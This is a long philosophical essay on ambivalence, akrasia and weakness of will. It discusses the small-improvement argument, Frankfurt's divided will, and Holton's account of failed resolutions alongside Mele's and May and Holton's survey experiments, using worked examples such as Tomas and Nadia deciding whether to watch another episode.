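Tomas considers the shorter episode and is as stuck as before. He doesn't judge *W+* better than *S*, so he can't consistently hold that *S* and *W* are equally good. He neither prefers one of them to the other nor ranks them as equal.

The test works only if the improvement is real but small. If his employer gave him the next day off, Tomas would probably watch the episode without hesitating, whether his options had been tied or he had been ambivalent.

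### What the small-improvement test leaves open

The test shows that Tomas's ranking has a gap. In the usual notation, *x* ≽ *y* means that *x* is at least as good as *y*, and a ranking is complete if, for any two options, *x* ≽ *y* or *y* ≽ *x* or both. In a tie both hold, but for Tomas neither does. van Hees et al. present the argument in two versions. The first is about which options are in fact at least as good as others, and its conclusion is that the values themselves leave the options unranked. The second is about what a person prefers, and its conclusion is only that the person leaves them unranked.

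Tomas's hesitation supports the version about preferences more directly. It doesn't show that sleep and television are incomparable in value. A sleep researcher might have very good reason to think that an extra forty minutes in bed would do Tomas more good, but Tomas would still be ambivalent if he hadn't reached that conclusion himself.

A gap in someone's ranking also doesn't make her ambivalent. A juror might have to compare a poem with a footbridge for a prize she thinks is silly. She can't say that either is better, and slightly improving the footbridge wouldn't change that. Her ranking has the same gap as Tomas's, but she isn't torn, because she doesn't care which entry wins. The test can rule out a tie, but we need to know what she wants before we can call her ambivalent.

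There are other explanations for the gap besides incomparable options. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the reasoning can't distinguish options that are truly incomparable from options for which "better than" is too vague to give an answer. Perhaps "a better evening" is vague in the way "tall" is, and Tomas's choice is a borderline case. One can also question the step from a tie to a preference for *W+*. If Tomas treats evenings as equal whenever they are close enough, five minutes might make *W+* better than *W* without making it better than *S*. Raleigh, in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, concludes that the argument as usually presented can't decide whether to give up complete rankings or this kind of transitivity, and that we need independent reasons for choosing. The choice matters less for Tomas than for theories of value, because if he doesn't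 regard the two evenings as equally good and can't say which is better, he is unsettled on either view.

Missing information can produce the same result. Suppose Tomas's neighbour would sleep if he had an early shift tomorrow and would watch the episode if he didn't, but he hasn't heard whether the shift is on. He can't say which option is better, and making the episode five minutes shorter wouldn't settle the question, but a message from his manager would. Tomas already knows when he has to get up, how tired he will be and how much he likes the series, and no message would settle the question for him in the same way.

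Feldman and Hazlett use a more serious case to show that ambivalence can survive full information. A person wants a child because she wants to nurture someone from the start of their life and is curious who they would be. She also wants not to have one, because she values her sleep and her freedom and worries about the life the child might lead. She keeps all of this in mind and still judges neither option better. They contrast her with someone who wants foie gras only while he manages not to think about the goose. Unlike hers, his desires conflict because he keeps losing sight of something he knows.

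They argue that both of her desires can be responses to something real, because each of her options, like each of Tomas's, is good in some respect. Learning more facts may strengthen both desires and leave her no closer to a conclusion.

Frankfurt sometimes says that the ambivalent person doesn't know what he really wants, which sounds as if he were missing a fact about himself. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* warns that this wording is misleading, because on Frankfurt's view there is no such fact to find. People do sometimes discover that they secretly preferred one option all along, and Tomas might discover this by watching his own habits for a month, but not if he is ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense.

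Another possibility is that his desires are not really opposed. The philosopher Frank Jackson argued this about a man who would like wine with his dinner but has logic exercises to mark afterwards. The man ranks an evening of marking above an evening with wine, and an evening with wine above an otherwise identical evening without it. His liking for the wine consists only in the second ranking, which doesn't conflict with the first. Feldman and Hazlett accept that some apparent conflicts can be explained away like this, but reply that it works here because the man prefers to do the marking. If he had no preference between marking and wine, and judged neither better, he would not have the first ranking, and the conflict could not be explained away like this.

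### Unsettled judgment and divided will

Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence by what the person has failed to judge. In *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt instead says that "what is divided is neither a person's reason nor his affects, but his will". Both descriptions fit Tomas, but they don't always apply to the same person.

Suppose that after a month's thought Aoife concludes that moving to Italy would be best overall. She has weighed her partner, her parents and her work, and she would advise a friend in exactly her position to go. Although her judgment is settled, her will is divided, because she hasn't come to stand behind the desire to go. She wants her ambition to win, and also wants her attachment to home to win. Sometimes she catches herself hoping that the institute will withdraw the offer. She isn't akratic, because she hasn't yet done anything against her judgment. She isn't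 tempted in Frankfurt's sense either, since she has never rejected the wish to stay.

If hoping that the offer falls through meant that Aoife hadn't really judged going to be best, then an undivided will would be part of what it means to judge, much as Hare made obedience part of what it means to accept a command. Her judgment is about which of two lives would be better to lead. Whether she fully sides with one of her desires is a question about her motives, and people often decide which life is better long before they settle that question. Gunnarsson allows for a gap of roughly this kind. He notes that a person's overall judgment may not express what she values most, because her emotions may favour something else. He therefore defines ambivalence by the failure to reach an overall "evaluation", which includes her emotional attitudes as well as her judgments. Aoife might have a judgment and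 still lack an evaluation in his sense.

Conversely, a person's will can be united even though she has reached no judgment about which option is best. A young cellist may see the attractions of both a life in music and the career in law that her parents have offered to pay for, and be unable to rank them. Still, she is fully committed to music and has no wish for her attraction to law to prevail.

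The word also has a wider use than either of these. The philosopher Hili Razinsky counts as ambivalence any pair of opposed attitudes that one person holds towards the same thing, and psychologists who measure ambivalence often use the word in a similarly broad way. *Mental Conflict*, a short essay from the London School of Economics, describes ambivalence as two opposing attitudes that also make up a single, "tension-fraught" one. It argues that an ambivalent person may be conflicted about the whole of a thing, and isn't always just responding to different aspects of it. One of its examples is Levi, who is ambivalent about his mother but, as described, need not have a decision to make about her.

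This broad sense suits love, resentment and family life, but it is too broad for comparing Nadia with Tomas. Nadia is both for and against watching the next episode, so she would count as ambivalent, and so would someone who felt the same pull but went to bed on time. Frankfurt's sense is narrower, but Nadia may still count as ambivalent. If she accepts her desire for the series and has not fully sided against it, her will may be divided even though she judges it best to stop. A person can be ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense with or without a better judgment to act against, and she could be akratic only if she has one.

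The unqualified term "ambivalence" is therefore best kept for unsettled judgment, in which a person counts both options or desires as her own but has concluded neither that one is better overall nor that they are equally good. "Divided will" can serve for Frankfurt's condition when it occurs without unsettled judgment. Defining ambivalence by judgment also makes it easier to identify, because one can usually ask the person. Tomas can say whether he thinks it best to sleep, while Frankfurt's opposed tendencies may be unconscious, and other people may notice them before the person who has them does.

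Under this definition, someone can be ambivalent and yet always act the same way. Feldman and Hazlett point out that the person with the éclair might flip a coin, eat the pastry, and still have no view about whether eating it was better. Tomas could go to bed at eleven every night for a year, because his flatmate complains about the noise or because he has lost the remote control, without deciding whether that is better.

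## Weakness of will as a failed resolution

Suppose that at four in the afternoon, tired after a day of meetings, Nadia had decided to be asleep by eleven. She made the decision partly because she knew that the evening's episode would probably end on a cliffhanger and that she would want to see the next one. At eleven she plays the next episode anyway. As before, she acts against her better judgment, but now she also abandons a decision she made to resist this very desire.

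Richard Holton argued in 1999 that people are weak-willed when they give up on a resolution. He claimed that this is what ordinary people mean by weakness of will, not akrasia, which is acting against one's better judgment. His distinction between the two failures has held up better than his claim about ordinary people, which he later tested in surveys and largely gave up.

### What a resolution is and why people make one

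Intentions are useful even when nobody expects to be tempted. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton (2003) follows Bratman and says that intentions close off deliberation and help people coordinate. If Tomas intends to meet a friend at the cinema at seven, he can stop comparing films, and the friend can plan her evening around the meeting.

A resolution also protects the result of earlier reasoning from later temptation. In Holton's example, someone judges that it would be better to work this evening than to do any of several more enjoyable things. Working is also what he most wants now, but he expects to want something else more by the evening. He therefore decides now, intending the decision to stand firm against those later desires. Holton first called such decisions "contrary inclination defeating intentions", then switched to "resolutions" because it is easier to say. *Reconsidering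 Resolutions* (Liberman, 2016) gives the everyday examples of procrastinating less and exercising more, which people very much want to achieve but expect to find difficult.

In a review of Holton's 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet divides a resolution into two intentions. Nadia intends to be asleep by eleven, and she also intends not to drop that plan when she wants to watch another episode. Someone who planned to go to bed at eleven because there was nothing else to do would have only the first intention. If she then stayed up, she would have changed her plan without breaking a resolution.

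These inclinations need not be pleasant. Joshua May and Holton mention a stranded climber who resolves to cut off his arm, which is stuck between two rocks. He makes the resolution partly to overcome a powerful urge to leave the arm alone, though we might not say that he is tempted to do so. On this account, fear, pain and tiredness can all tempt a person.

It is less obvious why a decision made at four o'clock should have any influence at eleven, when the desire to watch has grown. Holton discusses a smoker who would rather give up for good soon than never, but just before each cigarette would rather smoke it than resist, because one cigarette will do little harm. These preferences are consistent, since she can smoke this cigarette and still give up soon. But if she always acts on her strongest desire, she will always plan to stop after the next cigarette.

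Someone who thinks that people do always act on their strongest desire might reply that the smoker also has a strong desire to be resolute. Once she has picked a date for stopping, she can't satisfy that desire if she smokes on that date, even though she chose the date arbitrarily. Or she may have come to believe that everything depends on the next cigarette, an approach that Holton credits to George Ainslie. She would then need two beliefs:

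- **Effective.** If I resist this cigarette, I'll give up smoking for good.
- **Necessary.** If I don't resist this cigarette, I won't give up smoking for good.

If she doesn't believe Effective, she has no reason to think resisting will achieve anything, and if she doesn't believe Necessary, she can smoke this one and plan to stop later. Both beliefs are open to doubt, because refusing cigarettes may get harder over the first few weeks and many people quit only after several attempts.

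Holton mainly objects that neither reply fits what resisting feels like. If keeping a resolution were just a matter of a stronger desire outweighing a weaker one, it should feel like choosing from a long and attractive menu. But it usually takes effort, and people who give up a resolution may feel shame or guilt that they don't feel about a dish they didn't order. He adds that people's blood pressure and pulse rise when they have to control their emotions, attention or thoughts. He concludes that willpower is a separate faculty that, along with the strength of people's desires and intentions, helps determine what they do.

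The physical signs show that self-control takes effort, but not that it needs a separate faculty. Ginet wants more philosophical work on what that claim means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have increasingly questioned the older "ego depletion" model of willpower, and the people who resist temptation best may be those whose habits keep it from arising. Nadia might sleep more if she kept the television out of her bedroom than if she resolved harder. But Holton's account of weakness doesn't depend on his account of willpower. It requires only that people make resolutions and sometimes fail to keep them when they should.

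### When giving one up is weakness

On Holton's definition, a person is weak-willed when she unreasonably revises a resolution in response to the inclinations she made it to defeat. Many people who don't do what they intended fall outside this definition. The Stanford entry describes a runner who intends to run five miles tomorrow evening but breaks a leg in the morning. The runner isn't weak-willed for staying at home. She would be weak-willed if she had resolved on Monday to run on Tuesday, expecting to feel listless by then, and stayed at home on Tuesday because she felt listless.

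A person can also change her plans for a poor reason without being weak-willed. Holton imagines a diner who intends to eat in one restaurant but goes to another because of a new desire. He says she could be called fickle, and the Stanford entry calls such changes caprice. The new desire might be as strong as the runner's listlessness, but the diner had not formed her intention in order to resist it.

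Alison McIntyre pointed out to Holton that a person is weak-willed only if the desire that defeats their resolution is of the kind they were guarding against. Suppose Nadia made her resolution with the series in mind, and her sister phones at a quarter to eleven. If Nadia stays up for an hour because she enjoys the conversation, she has let a desire override her resolution. But she did not make the resolution to guard against that kind of desire, so she is not weak-willed in Holton's sense.

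Holton allows another exception for people who come to think that a resolution rested on a false premise. If Nadia becomes convinced that tomorrow's first meeting is at noon, she isn't weak-willed to stay up, even if she has no good grounds. But she would be weak-willed if she persuaded herself of this only because she wanted to see what happened next. An observer would find it hard to tell the two cases apart, and Nadia might too.

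Holton's example of a silly resolution shows why the definition includes the word "unreasonably". Someone resolves to go two days without water to see what it feels like, and after one day is desperately thirsty. He was preparing to resist exactly this thirst, but Holton is reluctant to call him weak-willed if he drinks. If anything, someone who carried on would be at fault for being stubborn. Holton therefore also defines strength of will as keeping one's resolutions when it is reasonable to keep them.

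The definition needs some account of when it is reasonable to revise a resolution. Holton, as Ginet reports it, asks what general habits it would be reasonable for a person to have. One good habit is not to reconsider a resolution unless you learn something relevant. Nadia has learned nothing since four o'clock that bears on her decision, because she was already expecting a cliffhanger. If she follows this habit, she will not reconsider, which is safer than deciding again while temptation may be altering her judgment. If her manager had cancelled the morning's meetings, she could reasonably have reconsidered.

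A puzzle by Gregory Kavka tests this answer. On Monday, someone offers to pay you a huge sum on Tuesday if by then you intend to drink a toxin on Wednesday. You keep the money whether or not you drink. On Wednesday you have the money and no new information, since you knew on Monday that you would be in this position. The habit of not reconsidering resolutions therefore supports drinking the toxin. Bratman thinks it would be irrational not to reconsider. Ginet finds Holton's own view mixed, because it is also a good habit to reconsider a resolution once the reasons for it have gone.

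Ginet suggests that a person who makes an ordinary resolution, unlike the person offered the reward, thinks that changing her mind later would be a mistake. At four o'clock, Nadia would say this about any conclusion she might reach at eleven in favour of another episode. The person offered the reward thinks on Monday that changing her mind on Wednesday would be entirely correct. This explains why it makes sense for Nadia, but not for the person offered the reward, to hope that she won't reconsider. The word "unreasonably" is still needed, however, because the person who gives up water may also have thought beforehand that drinking early would be a mistake.

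### How a failed resolution differs from akrasia

On Holton's account, the weak-willed person acts against an intention, and need not be acting against her better judgment. Holton describes a man who is convinced that all the arguments favour giving up meat, but who goes on eating it. He may have repeatedly vowed to stop and kept giving in, or he may cheerfully admit that he is inconsistent and say he never intended to stop. He is akratic either way, but Holton would call him weak-willed only if he has been breaking his vows. Holton finds the cheerful man's conduct "very odd, indeed culpable", but doesn't think it is what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will.

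A failed resolution can also be a conflict between a person's earlier and later states of mind. If Nadia changes her mind at five to eleven about what is best, she is no longer akratic when she presses play. On Holton's account she may still be weak-willed, because she resolved at four not to let the wish for another episode change her mind.

In 1999 Holton invented Christabel, an unmarried Victorian lady, to show that a person can be weak-willed without being akratic. She has resolved to begin an affair that she considers morally wrong and expects to be disastrous. At the last moment she loses her nerve and pulls out, without reconsidering the pros and cons. She judged all along that it was best not to have the affair, so she isn't akratic, but she is weak-willed because fear made her abandon her resolution.

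If Christabel had gone ahead, she would have been akratic but kept her resolution despite her fear. In *Strong-willed Akrasia*, Yao discusses the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgment, and says that even philosophers who distinguish weakness of will from akrasia have paid this possibility little attention. Yao also notes that writers such as Amélie Rorty and Thomas Hill had distinguished the two before Holton did.

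The separation also affects theories of self-control. In *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, Cohen and Handfield argue that Michael Smith's account of weakness as an unexercised rational capacity can't cover people who are weak-willed without going against their better judgment. They add a capacity they call resolve, which is the capacity to hold firmly to one's intentions. A person like Christabel could then exercise good judgment and still have too little resolve.

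### Two objections to Holton's account

Holton's requirement that the revision be unreasonable is open to dispute. *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (Dodd 2007) discusses his view that someone who revises an intention is weak-willed only if she should not have revised it, and the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry list Dodd as questioning this condition. One reason to question it is that whether a person gave in seems to be a question about her, but Holton makes the answer depend partly on whether the resolution was worth keeping. Without the condition, the thirsty man is weak-willed but sensible, which isn't absurd, since he set out to overcome his thirst and failed.

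In Holton's favour, people use "weak-willed" as a criticism, and it is strange to criticise someone for drinking when holding out would have been worse. We could say that the thirsty man tried and failed to control himself, which McIntyre counts as a defect in its own right, without calling him weak-willed. This accommodates most of the objection's appeal and keeps the requirement of unreasonableness. Without that requirement, we would have to call anyone who wisely gave up a bad resolution under pressure weak.

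Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, accepts that Holton has found a distinct failure but thinks it is secondary to akrasia and depends on it. Her idea of akrasia comes from Aristotle and is narrower than acting against one's better judgment. Someone who is akratic in her sense repeatedly goes for whatever is immediately attractive, and neglects things that he recognises as better but hasn't learned to find attractive. A resolution is his attempt to deal with this pattern once he has noticed it. She compares such attempts to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast, and thinks they will often fail because the pattern is still there.

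Nadia fits this description well if she made her resolution because of what she did on previous nights. The climber doesn't, because he resolves to cut off his arm on a single afternoon and isn't trying to correct a habit. If he unreasonably gives up because of the pain, he meets Holton's definition, but his action doesn't belong to the series of similar actions that Radoilska says akrasia requires. Her account may still be right about many resolutions to diet, study or get up earlier.

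Radoilska also argues that Holton has only restated the old problem. If judging an action best isn't enough to make a person intend it, she says, the puzzle about akrasia will return as a puzzle about acting against one's intention. But the two kinds of meat-eater suggest that these are different puzzles. The cheerful one judges that he should stop but never forms the intention, while the other repeatedly forms it and can't keep it.

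Radoilska's criticism of the Christabel example is more damaging. Christabel knows that there are compelling reasons against the affair, and she made her resolution to resist them. Radoilska argues that Christabel is right to be afraid and that losing her nerve is a very good response to those reasons. If so, pulling out is not unreasonable, and Christabel isn't weak-willed even by Holton's definition. Holton would then lose his clearest example of weakness of will without akrasia.

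One reply is that Christabel's fear may have had little to do with her reasons. If she would have lost her nerve in the same way over a plan she approved of, she was lucky that this plan was bad, and we can criticise her for giving way to fear. May and Holton later surveyed people about a story in which this is explicit. A boy named Rocky has promised his mother never to play tackle football and thinks it best not to play. He decides to play anyway but is too afraid to turn up, and he would have stayed away even if he had thought it best to play.

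Holton does accept that a person can do something good out of weakness. In the abstracts in his *Bibliography*, he says that Huckleberry Finn plausibly shows weakness of will when he abandons his resolve to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery. This is hard to reconcile with what Holton says about the man who resolves to go without water, since both would have been wrong to persist. Perhaps the difference is that Huck's resolution made sense by his own standards when he made it, while the thirsty man never had much reason to go without water, even from his own point of view. Holton would then have to judge reasonableness partly by what the person believes. That would also make it harder to excuse Christabel just because her plan was bad. But Christabel, unlike Huck on this reading, thought all along that her plan was wrong, so Radoilska's objection to that example still has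 some force.

### Mele's view and his surveys

Alfred Mele agrees with Holton that people can act against either their evaluative commitments, which are roughly their judgments about what would be best, or their executive commitments, which are roughly their resolutions. But in a 2010 paper he disagrees with Holton by arguing that ordinary people recognise weakness of will in both cases. On this view, the cheerful meat-eater is weak-willed, and so is Nadia, even if she never resolved to go to bed.

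Because the dispute is now about what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will", Mele asked some university students in his first study what they understood by the term. Eleven of them, about 15%, mentioned doing something you know or believe you shouldn't do. Only one mentioned going against a choice, decision, intention or resolution. He then asked a question with fixed answers. 49% picked doing something you believed or knew you shouldn't do, such as going to a party when you believed it would be better to stay home and study. Another 33% picked doing something you had decided or intended not to do, and 18% chose neither.

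These answers count against Holton's claim about how ordinary people would explain the phrase. May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, reply that the answers reveal little about how people use it. People are fairly good at recognising whether a word fits a particular case but poor at stating the rule they follow. For the same reason, linguists ask speakers whether a sentence sounds right but ignore the speakers' theories of grammar.

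Mele's later studies used a particular case. On New Year's Eve, Joe judges that it would be best to smoke his last cigarette that night. When his wife asks whether this is his New Year's resolution, he says, "Not yet." He hasn't decided to quit, and after forty years of smoking he would have to psych himself up to do it. He never makes the decision, and the next morning he lights a cigarette minutes after waking. In the story, he could have decided to quit and would have succeeded if he had.

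Joe goes against his better judgment but seems to break no resolution, so Holton should expect people to deny that he is weak-willed. But 80% agreed that "Joe displays some weakness of will in this story" and only 16% disagreed. The result was less clear when Mele reversed the statement to say that Joe "does not display any weakness of will", with 58% disagreeing and 38% agreeing. People with a firm opinion about Joe should have given matching answers to the two questions. In a further study with a yes-or-no question, 73% said that he displayed some weakness.

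May and Holton think the story may contain a resolution after all. Joe expects the decision to be hard and talks of steeling himself for it, so some readers may have thought that he had resolved to decide and then failed to. They also point out that "some weakness of will" is a very modest charge, which a person could accept while thinking that weakness of will is mainly about broken resolutions. Both points are fair, but they don't rescue Holton's original claim. Most people saw weakness in Joe however Mele worded the question, and only a rather careful reader would find the hidden resolution.

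### May and Holton's experiments

May and Holton wrote stories that varied whether a person went against a judgment, a resolution, both or neither. The 97 participants in their first experiment were mostly students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each read one of four stories and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), a statement that the main character displayed weakness of will in a particular action:

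- Newman thinks it best to diet, and plans to, because his doctor has warned him about a heart attack. After two weeks he eats several donuts that a co-worker has brought in.
- Christabel, who is happily married in this version, thinks an affair would be wrong and disastrous. She plans to have it anyway and does.
- Rocky, the boy who promised not to play football, decides to play against his better judgment and is then too afraid to turn up.
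- Kima thinks it would be best to seduce a colleague, cares little about her husband's feelings, and carries out her plan.

The second experiment had 274 participants and used one character in all four stories. Carl has always wanted to go skydiving but concludes, on his doctor's advice, that it would be best not to. In some of the stories he resolves to stay at home, and in the others he resolves to jump. He then either keeps or breaks his resolution. The average ratings in the two experiments were:

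| What the person goes against | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment and resolution | 5.57 (Newman) | 4.01 (Carl gives in and jumps) |
| Judgment only | 4.29 (Christabel) | 3.00 (Carl resolves to jump and does) |
| Resolution only | 4.19 (Rocky) | 3.54 (Carl resolves to jump but is too scared) |
| Neither | 3.08 (Kima) | 2.00 (Carl resolves to stay home and does) |

In both experiments, going against a judgment and going against a resolution each raised ratings significantly. This contradicts Holton's 1999 view that only the resolution matters. But Mele's either-or view predicts that Christabel and Rocky would score nearly as high as Newman, and they scored more than a point lower. A view that required both violations would wrongly predict that they would score about as low as Kima.

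In the first experiment, each violation added a little over a point, and the two together added about two and a half. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary notion of weakness of will is a cluster, or prototype, concept. A clear case has several typical features, and people are less willing to apply the term when a case has fewer of them. Going against a judgment and breaking a resolution both count towards weakness of will, but neither alone is enough for people to apply the term confidently.

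Responses were more divided than this conclusion suggests. Half of those who read about Christabel agreed that she was weak-willed, a third disagreed, and only 17% chose the midpoint. Rocky's readers were similarly split, with 50% agreeing and 27% disagreeing. The averages near 4 therefore mostly reflect disagreement between readers rather than individual uncertainty. People might share one loose concept but draw the line in different places, or they might have different, stricter concepts. Because each person read only one story, the averages can't show which explanation is right. However, May and Holton report that participants' written explanations in the second experiment often mentioned sticking to a choice or succumbing to temptation, which suggests that many had a similar idea in mind.

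The second experiment also raised a puzzle, because ratings fell by roughly a point overall. Even when Carl went against both his judgment and his resolution, the average was only 4.01. The most common answer to that story was 6, but a sizable group answered 2. May and Holton considered whether people were reluctant to call it weakness when someone jumps out of a plane, but noted that Carl doesn't jump in two of the stories. They suspected that ratings fell partly because skydiving, unlike adultery, isn't morally bad.

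To test this, they gave 117 students a story about Phil, who resolves to stay at home and read. His friends persuade him to go out, though he still thinks staying in would be better. In some versions he should be reading French classics for a class he has joined, and in others neo-Nazi texts for a group he has joined. His friends plan either to have a pizza and watch a film, or to drink too much and pick fights with local immigrant kids. The average ratings for the French student and the neo-Nazi were 5.23 and 4.89 when the evening out was harmless, and 5.73 and 5.52 when it was violent.

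The badness of what Phil did had a barely significant effect (p = 0.045), while the badness of what he had resolved to do had no detectable effect. May and Holton added moral or social badness to the features of an action that make people readier to see weakness of will in it. They noted that badness affected people's confidence, since the average response was on the "agree" side in every version.

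This result doesn't explain Carl's low ratings well. Phil, who gave up his French reading for a harmless evening of pizza and a film, scored 5.23, more than a point above Carl's 4.01 for a parachute jump. Both men went against a judgment and a resolution, and neither did anything immoral. Something particular to skydiving seems to have lowered Carl's score, and the courage it takes to jump may be part of the reason after all.

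### What the surveys haven't tested

The stories in which a person goes against only a judgment can also be complicated by a resolution the person keeps. Christabel goes through with a plan, and Carl forces himself out of the plane despite being terrified. Carl is akratic, but Yao would say he also acts with a strong will. His low score of 3.00 may reflect the resolution he kept as much as the judgment he ignored. By contrast, the cheerful meat-eater and the version of Nadia who made no resolution go against a judgment without keeping any contrary resolution. Of the characters in these surveys, Mele's Joe comes closest to them, and most people thought he showed some weakness.

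It is also unclear how many of the characters are akratic in the strict sense. Newman feels guilty after eating the donuts because he went against "what he thought was best", but we don't know whether he still thought so while eating them. Phil's case is clearer, since when he gives in, he thinks it would be better to stay at home and read.

Later experimenters have continued to vary judgments, resolutions and moral badness. Some have also asked whether people see weakness of will when a person violates neither a judgment nor a resolution. Earlier answers suggested that some might, since only 63% of the people who read about Kima denied that she was weak-willed. May and Holton thought that some of the others might have wanted to stigmatize her affair.

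But all the characters in Mele's stories and in May and Holton's judge some option to be best. Joe thinks he should quit, Carl thinks he should stay on the ground, and even Kima thinks it best to go ahead. None of them is like Tomas, though Holton's account allows for someone like him. According to Ginet, Holton thinks that people often choose an option without judging it best, sometimes because they can't compare the options and more often because they lack the time or resources to work out which is best. Tomas could toss a coin, resolve to be in bed by eleven every night in March, and give in to the series on the third.

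We can't infer what people would say about Tomas from the ratings for Rocky and for Carl when he is too scared to jump. Both of them break a resolution, but in doing so they do what they think best, and readers may have judged them less harshly for that reason. Tomas would not have this excuse, though he wouldn't be acting against his better judgment either.

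## Cases that seem to be both

Someone may or may not have a better judgment and, separately, may or may not have made a resolution, so there are four possible cases. In each, Nadia or Tomas plays the next episode at eleven.

| | Resolved to be asleep by eleven | Made no resolution |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges it best to sleep** | Nadia resolved at four, still thinks at eleven that she should stop, and watches. She is akratic and her resolution fails. | Nadia thinks she should stop but never resolved to, and watches. She is akratic. |
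| **Has no judgment about which is best** | Tomas tossed a coin, resolved to sleep by eleven every night in March, and gives in on the third. He is ambivalent and his resolution fails. | Tomas never resolved anything, and watches. He is ambivalent. |

The top left cell contains both forms of weakness of will. Coté (2024), in *Distinguer akrasie et faiblesse de la volonté*, gives an example from her own life. In April 2021 she met a friend for a walk in a park. She had a mask in her pocket, understood the public health rules and wanted to follow them, but she didn't put the mask on. She may have both acted against her judgment and given up her intention to wear the mask even though the pandemic was still going on.

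Coté also reports Sarah Stroud's suggestion that akratic people mostly do something they judge it better not to do, while people who give up a resolution mostly don't do something they intended to do. The contrast fits second helpings of dessert and missed runs. It doesn't help classify Nadia's case, because in the same forty minutes she watches when she thinks she shouldn't and doesn't go to bed when she intended to.

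### Resolving without a verdict

Holton allows people to choose without judging which option is best, so on his account Tomas can resolve to sleep without a verdict, meaning a settled answer of his own about which option is best overall. His resolution may look impossible because a resolution protects a conclusion from later temptation, and he has no verdict to protect. Holton even allows people to choose contrary to their judgment of what is best, as Ferrero (2012) notes in a review of Holton's book. Christabel did this when she resolved to have her affair.

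In *The Act of Choice*, Holton distinguishes choosing from picking at random. People who choose without first judging which option is better often draw on abilities that help them choose well, and they frequently form that judgment afterwards. After nine early nights, Tomas might find he now thinks sleep is better. If he then watched on the tenth night, he would be akratic, which he wasn't on the third.

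The lapse on the third counts as a failed resolution only if it is also unreasonable. Since the man doesn't think sleep is better than watching the episode, that depends on why he made the resolution. Suppose he wanted to find out what a month of early nights was like, or was tired of having the same argument with himself every evening. He can't learn what a month is like from two nights, and giving in starts the argument again. He has also learned nothing since the first of March that bears on the plan. So dropping it seems unreasonable, even though he still can't say whether sleep or the episode is better. If he made the resolution for no purpose, he may lose nothing by his own lights when he watches. He is then closer to the man who resolved to go without water, and it is harder to criticise him.

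Tomas's good reasons for keeping to his plan may lead him to judge that keeping to it is best. If he concludes that sleeping is better overall once he takes the experiment into account, he has a better judgment and moves to the top row of the table. But the experiment is only one more consideration in favour of sleep, and he may be no more able to weigh it against his free time than he was to weigh the alarm. Holton asks whether Tomas had a good habit of leaving resolutions alone, and Tomas can fall short of that without knowing what was best.

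Nobody can be akratic about a set of options while lacking a settled judgment about them, because akrasia requires such a judgment. Failing to keep a resolution doesn't require one, so a person can be ambivalent and fail to keep a resolution at the same time.

A person can be akratic about one set of options and ambivalent about another. Suppose Tomas has a flight at six tomorrow morning. He may be quite sure that he should sleep tonight and still have no idea how he should spend his evenings in general. If he stays up anyway, he is akratic about tonight and ambivalent about his evenings. He may then describe himself as undecided, which is true of his evenings in general but misleading about what he did tonight.

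### Deciding and still wanting the other thing

People can also still feel torn after they have decided. Swindell describes John, who is engaged to Chris and has a young daughter with her. John grew up Catholic but hasn't seriously practised since his teens. Over the past few months he has been returning to the Church and has begun to feel a deep calling to become a priest. He accepts both desires as his own. After inner turmoil, he commits to a life with Chris and their daughter.

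He still feels the other desire when he drives past a church or notices a book on Catholicism in a shop. Whenever he feels like looking at a web page for priests, he makes himself think about something else, and when he misses his involvement with the Church, he reminds himself of what he would lose. He starts therapy with Chris to improve their relationship.

Swindell calls this residual ambivalence and treats it as a milder degree of the condition that paralyzes Mr. X. Gunnarsson lists residual ambivalence as one of five ways of reacting to ambivalence, along with transformation, rejection, division and radical ambivalence. Treating it as a reaction fits John's case better, because John has settled what to do and Mr. X has not. If ambivalence is defined as unsettled judgment, "residual ambivalence" refers to what can remain after ambivalence has ended.

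Swindell considers the objection that her account can't distinguish residual ambivalence from temptation. Since she holds that people can be tempted by desires they accept as their own, John's wish to be a priest counts as a temptation. She concedes that every case of residual ambivalence is therefore also a case of temptation, and that such ambivalence can easily turn into weakness of will, as it would if John ran off to become a priest. She replies that not every temptation is a case of residual ambivalence, because people can also be tempted by desires they reject.

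Her reply is enough to distinguish the two notions. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would be glad to lose his craving. John might be relieved if his calling faded, but he would also lose something that mattered to him. Swindell distinguishes regretting how one ranked one's desires from regretting that one had to rank them at all. John has the second kind of regret, since he stands by his choice but is sorry that he couldn't have both lives. An addict who gets through a day without the drug has no such regret about missing it.

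But the concession does mean that we can't tell from how John copes with his conflict whether it is ambivalence or temptation. Someone resisting a desire he despised would also turn his thoughts away from the web page.

It is also unclear what John has settled. Swindell says that a person in his position resigns himself to a certain ordering of his desires and takes steps to act on the first of them. That is a decision, and John could make it without judging that family life is better than the priesthood. He would then be in the same cell as Tomas in March, with much more at stake. If he left Chris in a moment of longing, he might be giving up a resolution unreasonably, but he wouldn't be akratic. If he had judged that staying was best and still thought so as he packed, he would be akratic as well. If he spent a year thinking it over and concluded that he had been wrong, he would have changed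 his mind, and he would be neither weak-willed nor akratic. In judging that John would be weak-willed, Swindell assumes that John still wants his desire for a life with Chris to prevail when he leaves.

### When the judgment itself moves

The table describes a single moment, but people move between its cells. Liberman reports Holton's view that temptation often works by "corrupting one's judgement" and not simply by overcoming it. Holton calls this judgment shift and thinks it is what normally happens. A smoker who intended to stop usually changes her mind about whether to smoke a cigarette, rather than lighting it while thinking that she shouldn't.

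Holton traces many of these shifts to people's expectation that they will give in. Nadia would find it uncomfortable to believe both that it is best to stop and that she is about to carry on. She can remove the discomfort by giving up the first belief, which also lets her think well of what she is doing. Liberman points out that this doesn't explain why Nadia expects to give in. In Liberman's view, temptation makes it seem to people that they have a reason to do the tempting thing, or makes a real reason seem stronger than it is. A recovering alcoholic may believe he has no reason to drink the whiskey in front of him, even while it seems to him that he has one. His case also suggests that temptation can change how things seem to a person without causing a judgment shift.

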